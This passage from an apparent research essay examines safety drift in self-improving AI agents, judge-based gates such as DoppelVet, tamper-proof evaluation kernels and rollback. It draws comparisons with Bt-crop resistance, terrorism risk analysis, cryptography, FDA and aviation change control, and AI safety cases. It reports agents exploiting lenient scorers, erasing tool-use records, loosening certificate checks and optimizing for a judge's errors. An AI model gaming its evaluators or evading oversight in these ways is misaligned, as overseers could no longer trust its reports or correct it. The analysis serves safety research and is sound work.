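### Measured drift in safety

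Safety can also decline when nobody is scoring it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and learns from its own practice. On RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks, the study found that the agent's unsafe completion rate rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after this learning. The rate rose in eight of ten categories, including from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for tasks involving captchas. Some of the category percentages seem to be based on only about ten tasks, so the overall figure is more reliable than the breakdown.

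Part of the rise may reflect skill, because an agent that gets better at finishing tasks will also finish more harmful ones. Skill is a less convincing explanation for another result in the same study. After four models were trained on data they had generated, each one's share of safe answers fell by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points on all three safety tests. On RedCode, which tests how models handle risky coding requests, one model's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. Refusing takes little skill, so the training probably made the model less cautious.

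Saved experience can have a similar effect without any training. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for turning past work into reusable skills. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 then caused harm in a new session. Performance on ordinary tasks improved in 15 of the 21, so a gate that measured only usefulness would have passed most of them. A skill saved from a successful run can include an unsafe step along with a useful procedure. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that even harmless records can lead an agent to act when it should hold back, because they mostly describe how to complete tasks.

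### A gate that compares two changes

A gate cannot distinguish an unsafe change from a safe one if the two look identical in what it measures. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four candidate programs earned the same task score in the same number of steps, but two of them displaced the sushi. The existing gate measured only the score and the number of steps, so it had to treat all four alike. Adjusting its threshold could not help, because neither measure showed whether the sushi had been displaced.

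For each proposed change, DoppelVet searches for an alternative that gives the existing gate exactly the same readings but produces visibly different behaviour. It runs both from the same starting state and uses a language model to judge whether the proposed change is riskier than the alternative. It repeats the comparison with the order reversed and averages the two answers. If it finds no suitable alternative, it leaves the system unchanged.

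Duan and colleagues followed 464 starting programs through ten generations of changes, with monitoring and rollback switched off. They counted a program as degraded if its hidden safety score fell below its starting value in any generation:

| Gate | Degraded at some point | Still degraded at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Existing gate | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| One judge that sees only the proposed change | 10.78% | 4.74% |
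| Four judges that see only the proposed change | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.43% | 0% |

The fall from 30.39% to 0.43% was from 141 programs to two. Most of that improvement came from letting any judge watch the behaviour, and the comparison then removed most of the remaining programs. The candidates also came from small sets of programs, and nothing in the loop was learning which changes would pass the gate.

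The benefit was much smaller for agents that dealt with simulated customers. When DoppelVet chose which memories to keep, the agents broke rules in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 under the existing gate. In the 24 cases where two candidate memories led to different outcomes, DoppelVet chose the safer one 16 times, a result that random choice would match or beat about 8% of the time.

### Keeping the judge outside the loop

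A system that builds its own test for success can make an early mistake persist. In *SEAR* (2026), a language model controlled a simulated robot and had to determine for itself whether each attempt had succeeded. One run built a success detector in its first session and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Only three of these were failures, and nothing had moved in any of the three. The detector later passed 699 attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. Because a pass ended the attempt, the robot stopped 637 times without trying to grasp the object again. The run saved the detector's result as a fact, which carried over to every later session.

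Three failures were far too few for calibration. Even if they had been a random sample, catching all three would have been compatible with missing up to 63% of failures. The 91% also depends on how rarely the robot succeeded. If a detector passes every success and half of all failures, about 90% of its passes are wrong when the robot succeeds in 5% of attempts, but only 11% are wrong when it succeeds in 80%. The detector therefore does the most damage while a system is still learning and rarely succeeds.

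The run with this detector scored 4.6% overall, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. The detector probably explains much of the difference, though *SEAR* warns that identical setups often end with very different scores.

Cases like this support a design rule that a system must not be able to change how its own changes are evaluated. Wei and colleagues build this rule into their definition of a self-revising harness. An agent may revise its internal critics and provisional checks, but not the final assessment or the records that determine its result.

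*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) applies the rule to a research agent. The agent may edit the system's "genome", which contains prompts, tools, skills and the procedure for proposing changes. It cannot write to the "kernel", which contains the scoring programs, hidden test data, spending limits and version history. The kernel itself also records which tools the agent used, so an agent could not erase that evidence as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did.

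When the agent proposes a change, the kernel first checks that not a single byte of its own files has changed. It then tests the new version on tasks the agent can learn from and on tasks withheld from it. The kernel rejects the change if either score falls by more than 0.03 or the cost rises by more than half. If a score rises by more than 0.3, a person must review the change, which is sensible because such a large jump may mean the agent has found a flaw in the test.

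An evaluator that stays fixed can still be flawed. The Infinity Machine's agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round. In a mode where one agent writes the scoring program and others audit it, a score that rewarded change in the wrong direction passed every check. The gate itself has hardly been tested, since the system tried only once to adopt working rules it had written for itself, and the kernel rejected them on cost.

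Small regressions allowed at each change can also accumulate. Ten changes that each used the full allowance could lower the score by 0.3 and make the system 58 times as expensive. Wei and colleagues show that, in general, total regression can be as large as the sum of the allowances. A designer can prevent this by comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

### Keeping the judge accurate

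A judge that never changes can become less accurate as the system it judges changes. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) followed an image generator through five rounds of training. A frozen judge agreed less and less with an outside panel as the generator moved away from its starting point. Updating the judge on its own verdicts helped only briefly, and its best correlation with the panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. The evidence for updating a judge therefore also has to come from outside. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes one solution, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which replaces its judge only when a new one does better on a fixed set of known answers.

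A broken gate may also appear to work. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a gate that used a language model to score the diversity of new training data. Its operators trusted it because it always returned a score. When they tested it, they found three of the settings they relied on had never taken effect.

Even a sound judge needs new test cases. Wei and colleagues give a rule for admitting changes that keeps the chance of any mistaken admission over a whole run below δ. If each round tests up to K candidates on m new tasks, and there are T rounds, a candidate's measured improvement must exceed

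√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

With one candidate in each of 80 rounds, 200 tasks per round and δ at 5%, the gate accepts only improvements of more than 27 percentage points. To accept improvements of just over five points, it would need about 5,900 new tasks in every round. The formula is cautious, and sharper statistical methods would reduce these numbers. Even so, ordinary benchmark runs, which reuse a few hundred tasks, fall far short of a statistical guarantee.

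Good checks can help a system improve as well as restrain it. *VERSE* (2026) compared two runs of a self-revising optimizer that differed only in whether it could test its drafts on real tasks. In the run without testing, the optimizer added a cache that returned out-of-date results for repeated commands, which contributed to breaking three more tasks. It then attempted less and less, until it discarded its edits. In the run with testing, it spent its effort on better ways of testing.

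### Rechecking and rolling back

A change that passes its own test can break something that depends on it. In *SEAGym* (2026), an agent improved by adding code that made it check its answers. Later updates kept adding to this code until it produced messages in a format the rest of the program could not accept, and all 20 runs of the twentieth version crashed. Engineers can limit such failures by recording which parts each check relied on and treating its result as out of date when any of them changes. Change control in medicine and aviation also requires new evidence after some changes.

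Written advice can also depend on the controller in use when it was written. A robot's memory might contain a note to avoid a certain grasp because the current controller performs it badly. After an update the note may be false, but the robot will never find out if it keeps avoiding the grasp. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system that marks such advice as unverified whenever a new controller arrives. The system does the same when it rejects a new controller and returns to the old one, because the robot would otherwise follow notes about the rejected controller and avoid actions that the old one can perform.

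Rollback, which restores an earlier version of the software, involves more than copying back one file. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends restoring a set of compatible parts together. It also points out that no rollback can repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper. An agent that works only with software can also take irreversible actions, such as sending an email or publishing a password. Limits on what a new version may do during its trial therefore have to be in place before the trial starts.

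Removing the source of a fault may not remove the fault. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave HyperAgents some tasks that used untrusted security certificates. The system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Restoring a version from before the contaminated tasks would remove the instruction, but not any insecure code that customers had already installed.

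### Longer runs and stronger systems

A ten-generation trial is weak evidence of how a system will behave over 1,000 generations. If DoppelVet's rate of two degraded programs in 464 held for every ten generations, about 35% of programs would degrade at some point in 1,000 generations. The figure could be lower, since both programs had recovered by the tenth generation, or higher if the system learned what the gate overlooks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random errors by a judge mostly slow learning, but errors that a system can learn to trigger make its progress stall or collapse. A short trial may end before the system has learned to trigger such errors.

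Long runs can also stall unnoticed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey, describes a simulated robot study in which the changes kept passing their tests over 123 rounds of revision, but the robot never completed its main task. The robot's perception could not represent a relation that the task depended on, and the agent had been optimizing for the judge's errors. The survey found no study that tracks how several such failures interact over a long deployment.

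More capable systems may be harder to judge. In *Checking the Checkers*, one judge without correct answers to compare against rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, perhaps because stronger models make more plausible mistakes. The same gate could therefore do much worse on a later model than on the one it was tested on.

The models that judge changes are also improving. In Duan and colleagues' grid worlds, Claude Opus 5 ranked a harmful change as riskier than a safe one 99.4% of the time without any comparison, while the older GPT-4.1 did so 49% of the time. On customer-service conversations, Opus 5 did so 89.5% of the time. Stronger judges may keep up with stronger systems on simple tasks and fall behind on complicated ones, but none of these experiments lets both improve together for long enough to test this. A more informative trial would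 run for hundreds of generations with increasingly capable models on both sides, and measure safety with tests that neither the system nor its gate uses.

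## How other fields gain assurance when the hazard adapts or the product changes

Nobody has yet run a trial of that length on AI, but farmers have in effect run one on insects. Since 1996 they have planted crops that make their own insecticide, and pests that breed several times a year have had more than a hundred generations to adapt. Their experience also complicates Wiener's picture of nature as a devil that never changes its policy, because evolution is part of nature, and insects regularly evolve resistance to poisons without understanding them.

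### Slowing evolution down

Genetically engineered Bt crops carry a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium whose proteins kill some insects and are harmless to people. The protein binds to receptors in a caterpillar's gut, so a caterpillar with altered receptors may survive. If every field contains Bt cotton, the survivors can mate only with one another, and resistance spreads. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) reports that modellers in 1997 thought resistance could spread in as little as three years.

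Regulators responded by combining a high dose with a refuge. According to *Biotechnology and Solutions*, a high dose is enough toxin to kill at least 95% of the insects that carry a single copy of a resistance gene. A refuge is a nearby area of ordinary plants where insects without the gene survive in large numbers. A rare survivor from the Bt field will then almost certainly mate with an insect from the refuge. Their offspring inherit only one copy of the gene, and the high dose kills nearly all of those that feed on the Bt crop.

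Let q be the proportion of gene copies in the population that confer resistance. With random mating, a fraction q² of insects have two resistance copies. If q is 0.001, that is one insect in a million, while about one in 500 has a single copy. If a fraction f of the insects grow up in the refuge, and only those with two copies survive on the Bt crop, then q rises by about q²(1 − f)/f per generation while it is small. With a 20% refuge and q starting at 0.001, the rise in the first generation is about four millionths.

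Evolution goes much faster if insects with one copy sometimes survive. For their simulations, Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, took a figure from one cotton pest that amounts to 26% of the survival rate of insects with two copies. The table uses that figure in a simpler model, in which resistance has no drawbacks for the insect, and shows how many generations q takes to rise from 0.001 to 0.5:

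| Refuge | One-copy insects all die on the Bt crop | 26% of one-copy insects survive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | 5 |
| 20% | about 260 | 10 |

Each half of the strategy is weak without the other, and results from farm fields support this. Carrière and Tabashnik cite a review of single-toxin crops. Insects needed two copies of a resistance gene to be resistant in six of the nine cases where resistance stayed rare, and in none of the five where the crop stopped working properly.

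The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, provides the best comparison between countries. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that most growers in Arizona planted the required refuges from 1996 to 2005. The authorities then released 11.4 billion sterile moths by 2014. These served the same purpose as a refuge, because a resistant moth that mated with a sterile one left no offspring. In 2018 the US government declared the pest eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the mainland.

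India required refuges on at least 20% of cotton land, but farmers widely ignored the rule. Researchers found resistance to the first toxin in insects collected in 2008, and by 2015 resistance to cotton with two toxins was widespread. China had no refuge rule, and resistance there had begun to rise slowly by 2010. It fell after farmers adopted a cheaper hybrid seed, about a quarter of which happened to grow into plants without the toxin.

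Fabrick and colleagues found that resistance involved the same genes in all three countries, so they attribute the different outcomes to management. Whether resistance spread depended largely on whether farmers followed a rule that required them to give up part of their crop, though in China it depended on luck.

Farmers also plant crops that produce two toxins, so that an insect resistant to one will die of the other. Tabashnik contrasts Australia, which switched completely to two-toxin cotton while its bollworms were still vulnerable to both, with the United States, which grew one-toxin and two-toxin cotton side by side for eight years after a related pest had become resistant to the first toxin. The Australian insects remained vulnerable, while the American ones became resistant to both toxins. The species and the refuges also differed, so the timing of the switch may not be the only cause.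 But an insect that already resists one toxin only has to overcome the other to survive on two-toxin cotton. Similarly, if an AI developer adds a second filter after users have learned to evade the first, those users only have to learn to evade the second.

The strategy delays resistance but does not prevent it. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) examined 73 combinations of pest, toxin and country. By 2020, resistance had made the crop less effective in 26 of them, 17 showed early warnings of resistance, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. By April 2026, the number of cases in which resistance had made the crop less effective had reached at least 35, according to *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2026).

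Long success is also weaker evidence here than for colliders, because each year without resistance gives pests another year to evolve it. *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer* reports that the constant checks regulators required found no resistance in this pest for more than two decades, until it appeared in Nova Scotia in 2018. Relying on dose can also fail. *Dominant Inheritance of Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Corn in Busseola fusca* describes an African stem borer that needs only one copy of the gene to be resistant.

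### Attackers who respond to the analysis

Terrorists can respond to a defence, as insects do, but they can also respond to the study that recommended it. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk of attack with each of 28 biological agents. DHS used probabilistic risk analysis, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to a disaster, and asked experts how likely terrorists were to make each choice.

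A National Research Council committee reviewed this work in 2008 and advised the government not to base decisions on it until DHS had corrected it. Because terrorists watch the defences and adjust, the committee thought the probability of each choice they make should come out of the analysis rather than be supplied by experts at the start. It proposed models in which attackers see the defences and then pursue their own objectives.

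Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how an attacker who learns a risk estimate can make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two, which he expects to be well defended, and the bottom two, which he expects to fail, and carries out the third. Even unbiased experts would then be wrong, because the attacker used their ranking to choose his attack.

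Secrecy would not solve the whole problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one target, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or split the money and cut them to 200,000 at both. An attacker who knows only these odds chooses B. But suppose he can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Expected deaths are then as follows:

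| Defence | Attacker knows only the odds | Attacker learns whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence changes even though the defender has learned nothing new. A defender who can't tell which column applies can limit the worst expected loss to 144,000 by splitting the money. Brown and Cox recommend hedging this way and spending on resilience, so that hospitals and power grids recover quickly whatever the attacker chooses.

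Defenders of the probabilistic method made some good replies. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) argues that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, for earthquakes as much as for terrorists, so analysts can estimate the risk under present defences and again after a change. The paper suggests showing officials both estimates, since nobody can be sure that the terrorists have noticed the new defence. DHS (2008) said that its intelligence experts had already taken the terrorists' reasoning into account. It also objected that the committee's models assumed that terrorists knew which choices would do the most damage, which even the US government, with far better tools, could not always predict.

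Brown and Cox answered that experts cannot allow for facts that only the attacker knows. But the two sides disagree less than it seems, since Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might find out, and Ezell and colleagues include game theory among their tools. Numbers are useful for comparing defences as long as the analyst recalculates the attacker's choice for each one, rather than assuming the same probability of attack for all of them.

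AI developers face versions of both problems. Language models are trained on internet text, which includes descriptions of safety tests, so a model's training data may have described the test it is taking. And a coding agent that inspects a company's systems before acting gathers the same information an attacker would, even if it does so only to finish its task.

### Building a record by inviting attack

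Signature forgery doesn't occur in nature, so cryptographers create their own record of attacks by publishing their designs and asking people to break them. They usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key, a rule that dates from the nineteenth century.

In 1998, the American standards agency NIST announced 15 candidates for a new encryption standard. Cryptographers around the world, including the rival designers, attacked them for two years before NIST picked the one that became AES, today's main encryption standard. A later NIST contest showed the value of waiting. Experts had studied the idea behind SIKE, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers, for more than ten years. In 2022, before NIST had made SIKE a standard, two researchers broke a version of it in about an hour on a single processor core.

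Designers also write down an attacker model, a list of what the attacker can and cannot do. For messages on a network, they commonly assume that the attacker can read, block, alter and insert any message but cannot decrypt one without the key. They then make a claim about every attack within those limits instead of estimating how likely each attack is.

In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham advise designers to be explicit about their goals, their assumptions and the meaning of each message. Bob could impersonate Alice in Denning and Sacco's protocol because nothing she signed showed that the key was meant for him. Including his name in the signed text prevents this. The bank could similarly have protected its cards by tying each encrypted PIN to an account number.

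An attacker model can omit a possible attacker. The flaw in Needham's protocol appears only when an honest user starts a conversation with the attacker, who is also a legitimate user of the network. Someone who pictures attackers as outsiders is unlikely to look for it. For AI, the equivalent decision is whether to count the AI itself as a possible attacker, with whatever passwords, tools and knowledge of the company its job gives it.

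Even a scheme that has survived years of attack may have a flaw, so cryptographers plan to replace it. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule for the timing is that if data must stay secret for x years and moving to a new scheme takes y years, x + y must be less than z, the number of years until someone can break the old scheme. If a hospital must keep medical records private for 20 years and needs five years to change its software, its current scheme must hold for more than 25 years. Nobody knows z, and the weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 are a reminder that it can shrink suddenly.

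A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, provided its customers can manage without it. If the company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies, so the time needed to replace the model is effectively infinite.

### Approving changes in advance

Products can also change when no opponent is involved. In the United States, medical device manufacturers normally need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that improves whenever it learns from new scans. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, together with the device. The agency had already accepted such a plan in 2020, for software that guides users through heart ultrasound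 scans.

FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts. The company describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes separately and together. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and its maker expects to retrain it for new scanners. The plan would specify where the new images will come from, how many strokes the updated program must detect, how many false alarms it may raise, and what the company will do if the program falls short. If an update meets these conditions, the company can release it without another application, but a change outside the plan, such as using the program to look for tumours, generally needs one.

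Under this arrangement, the developer cannot adjust the acceptance criteria after seeing the results. The law also guards against gradual drift when a developer seeks approval for a new device because it is equivalent to an older one. The FDA compares the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under its change plan. The scheme depends on knowing in advance what will change and how to measure it. That is realistic for a stroke detector, but developers of general-purpose models often learn what a new version can do only after training it.

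Aviation regulators classify changes by their effects. In the United States, a change to an aircraft's design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. For a significant change, the manufacturer must generally show that the altered parts and everything the change affects meet the latest rules. If the redesign is extensive enough, the aircraft needs a new certificate.

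The Boeing 737 MAX shows that recertification protects against a change only when the people judging it know its full extent. Regulators approved the plane in 2017 as a variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its new software could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. During development, Boeing raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis it had submitted still gave the smaller figure, as the Seattle Times reported in 2019. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

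Engineers may also overlook a change when it affects only data and not code. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its last code release in February, and that code had run well for months. The faulty update contained only data, in a configuration file. An AI agent's prompts, memories and saved skills are data in the same sense, and changes to them can make the agent less safe while its program and weights stay the same.

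### What AI safety cases have borrowed

These practices are beginning to reach AI through safety cases. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, think updates are only one reason a system can't be assumed to stay fixed after certification. Developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, and a new prompt or tool can bring out behaviour that no specification mentioned. Lee and colleagues therefore want a safety case to make conditional claims, stating which version of the system it covers, what the system can reach, and which controls must be working.

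Several studies propose dynamic safety cases, which connect each claim to measurements from the running system. For example, if a company claims that its filter stops nearly all dangerous requests, a fall in the measured share stopped would prompt a new review of the claim. Lee and colleagues also propose that developers build the case with software that records every version, that government bodies or accredited outsiders check the evidence, and that a shared registry let auditors trace changes.

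Security engineers' practice of assuming an attacker has also carried over to AI. In a control safety case, the developer argues that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it. To test this, a red team (people who play the attacker) chooses the model's actions and tries to get something harmful past the safeguards. In an inability case, the developer argues instead that the model lacks the skill to do the harm, so its aims matter much less. This argument is simpler, but it stops holding as models become more capable.

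Lee and colleagues see a shift from completeness to adaptability, in which people trust a case because it can revalidate itself as the system changes. This suits changing systems, but a developer who may revise the evidence, the argument and the pass mark after every update can keep almost any case valid. The FDA's approach avoids this risk. At least the pass mark should stay fixed until someone independent agrees to change it.

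Continuous measurement also handles changes to a system better than it handles optimization that exploits gaps in the measurements, because retraining a model whenever a safety indicator drops can teach it to satisfy the indicator without becoming safer. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a government system that evaluates tenders. This is a reasonable way to test whether officials can use the templates, but a poor test of whether a safety case would hold against a capable system that benefits from gaps in the case.

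### Where the comparison stops

Bollworms evolve resistance to Bt crops through random mutations, without knowing about the refuges planted to slow it. A useful mutation spreads only as the insects breed, so farmers have a season or more to notice. *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops* proposes matching each level of evidence to a response, from closer monitoring to stronger action. This works when the hazard changes more slowly than people can respond. A language model can adapt faster because it can read about the defence, reason about it and try many approaches in an afternoon.

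Terrorists can read and reason, but DHS fairly argued that they know less than the government about what their weapons would do, so a model that assumes a perfectly informed attacker will overstate the danger. With AI, the defender may know less. An agent that has just written 50,000 lines of code may know the code's weak points better than the person who has to approve it.

Cryptographers face opponents as clever as themselves, so their methods come closest to what advanced AI would require. But no human red team could match a system more capable than any person. People can use other AI models as attackers, if they have reason to believe that those models are attacking as well as they can. Cryptographers can also define exactly what counts as a forged signature, and the forger does not normally help write the standard. AI models, by contrast, already write much of the code at the companies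 that build them, which can include the code that tests the next model.
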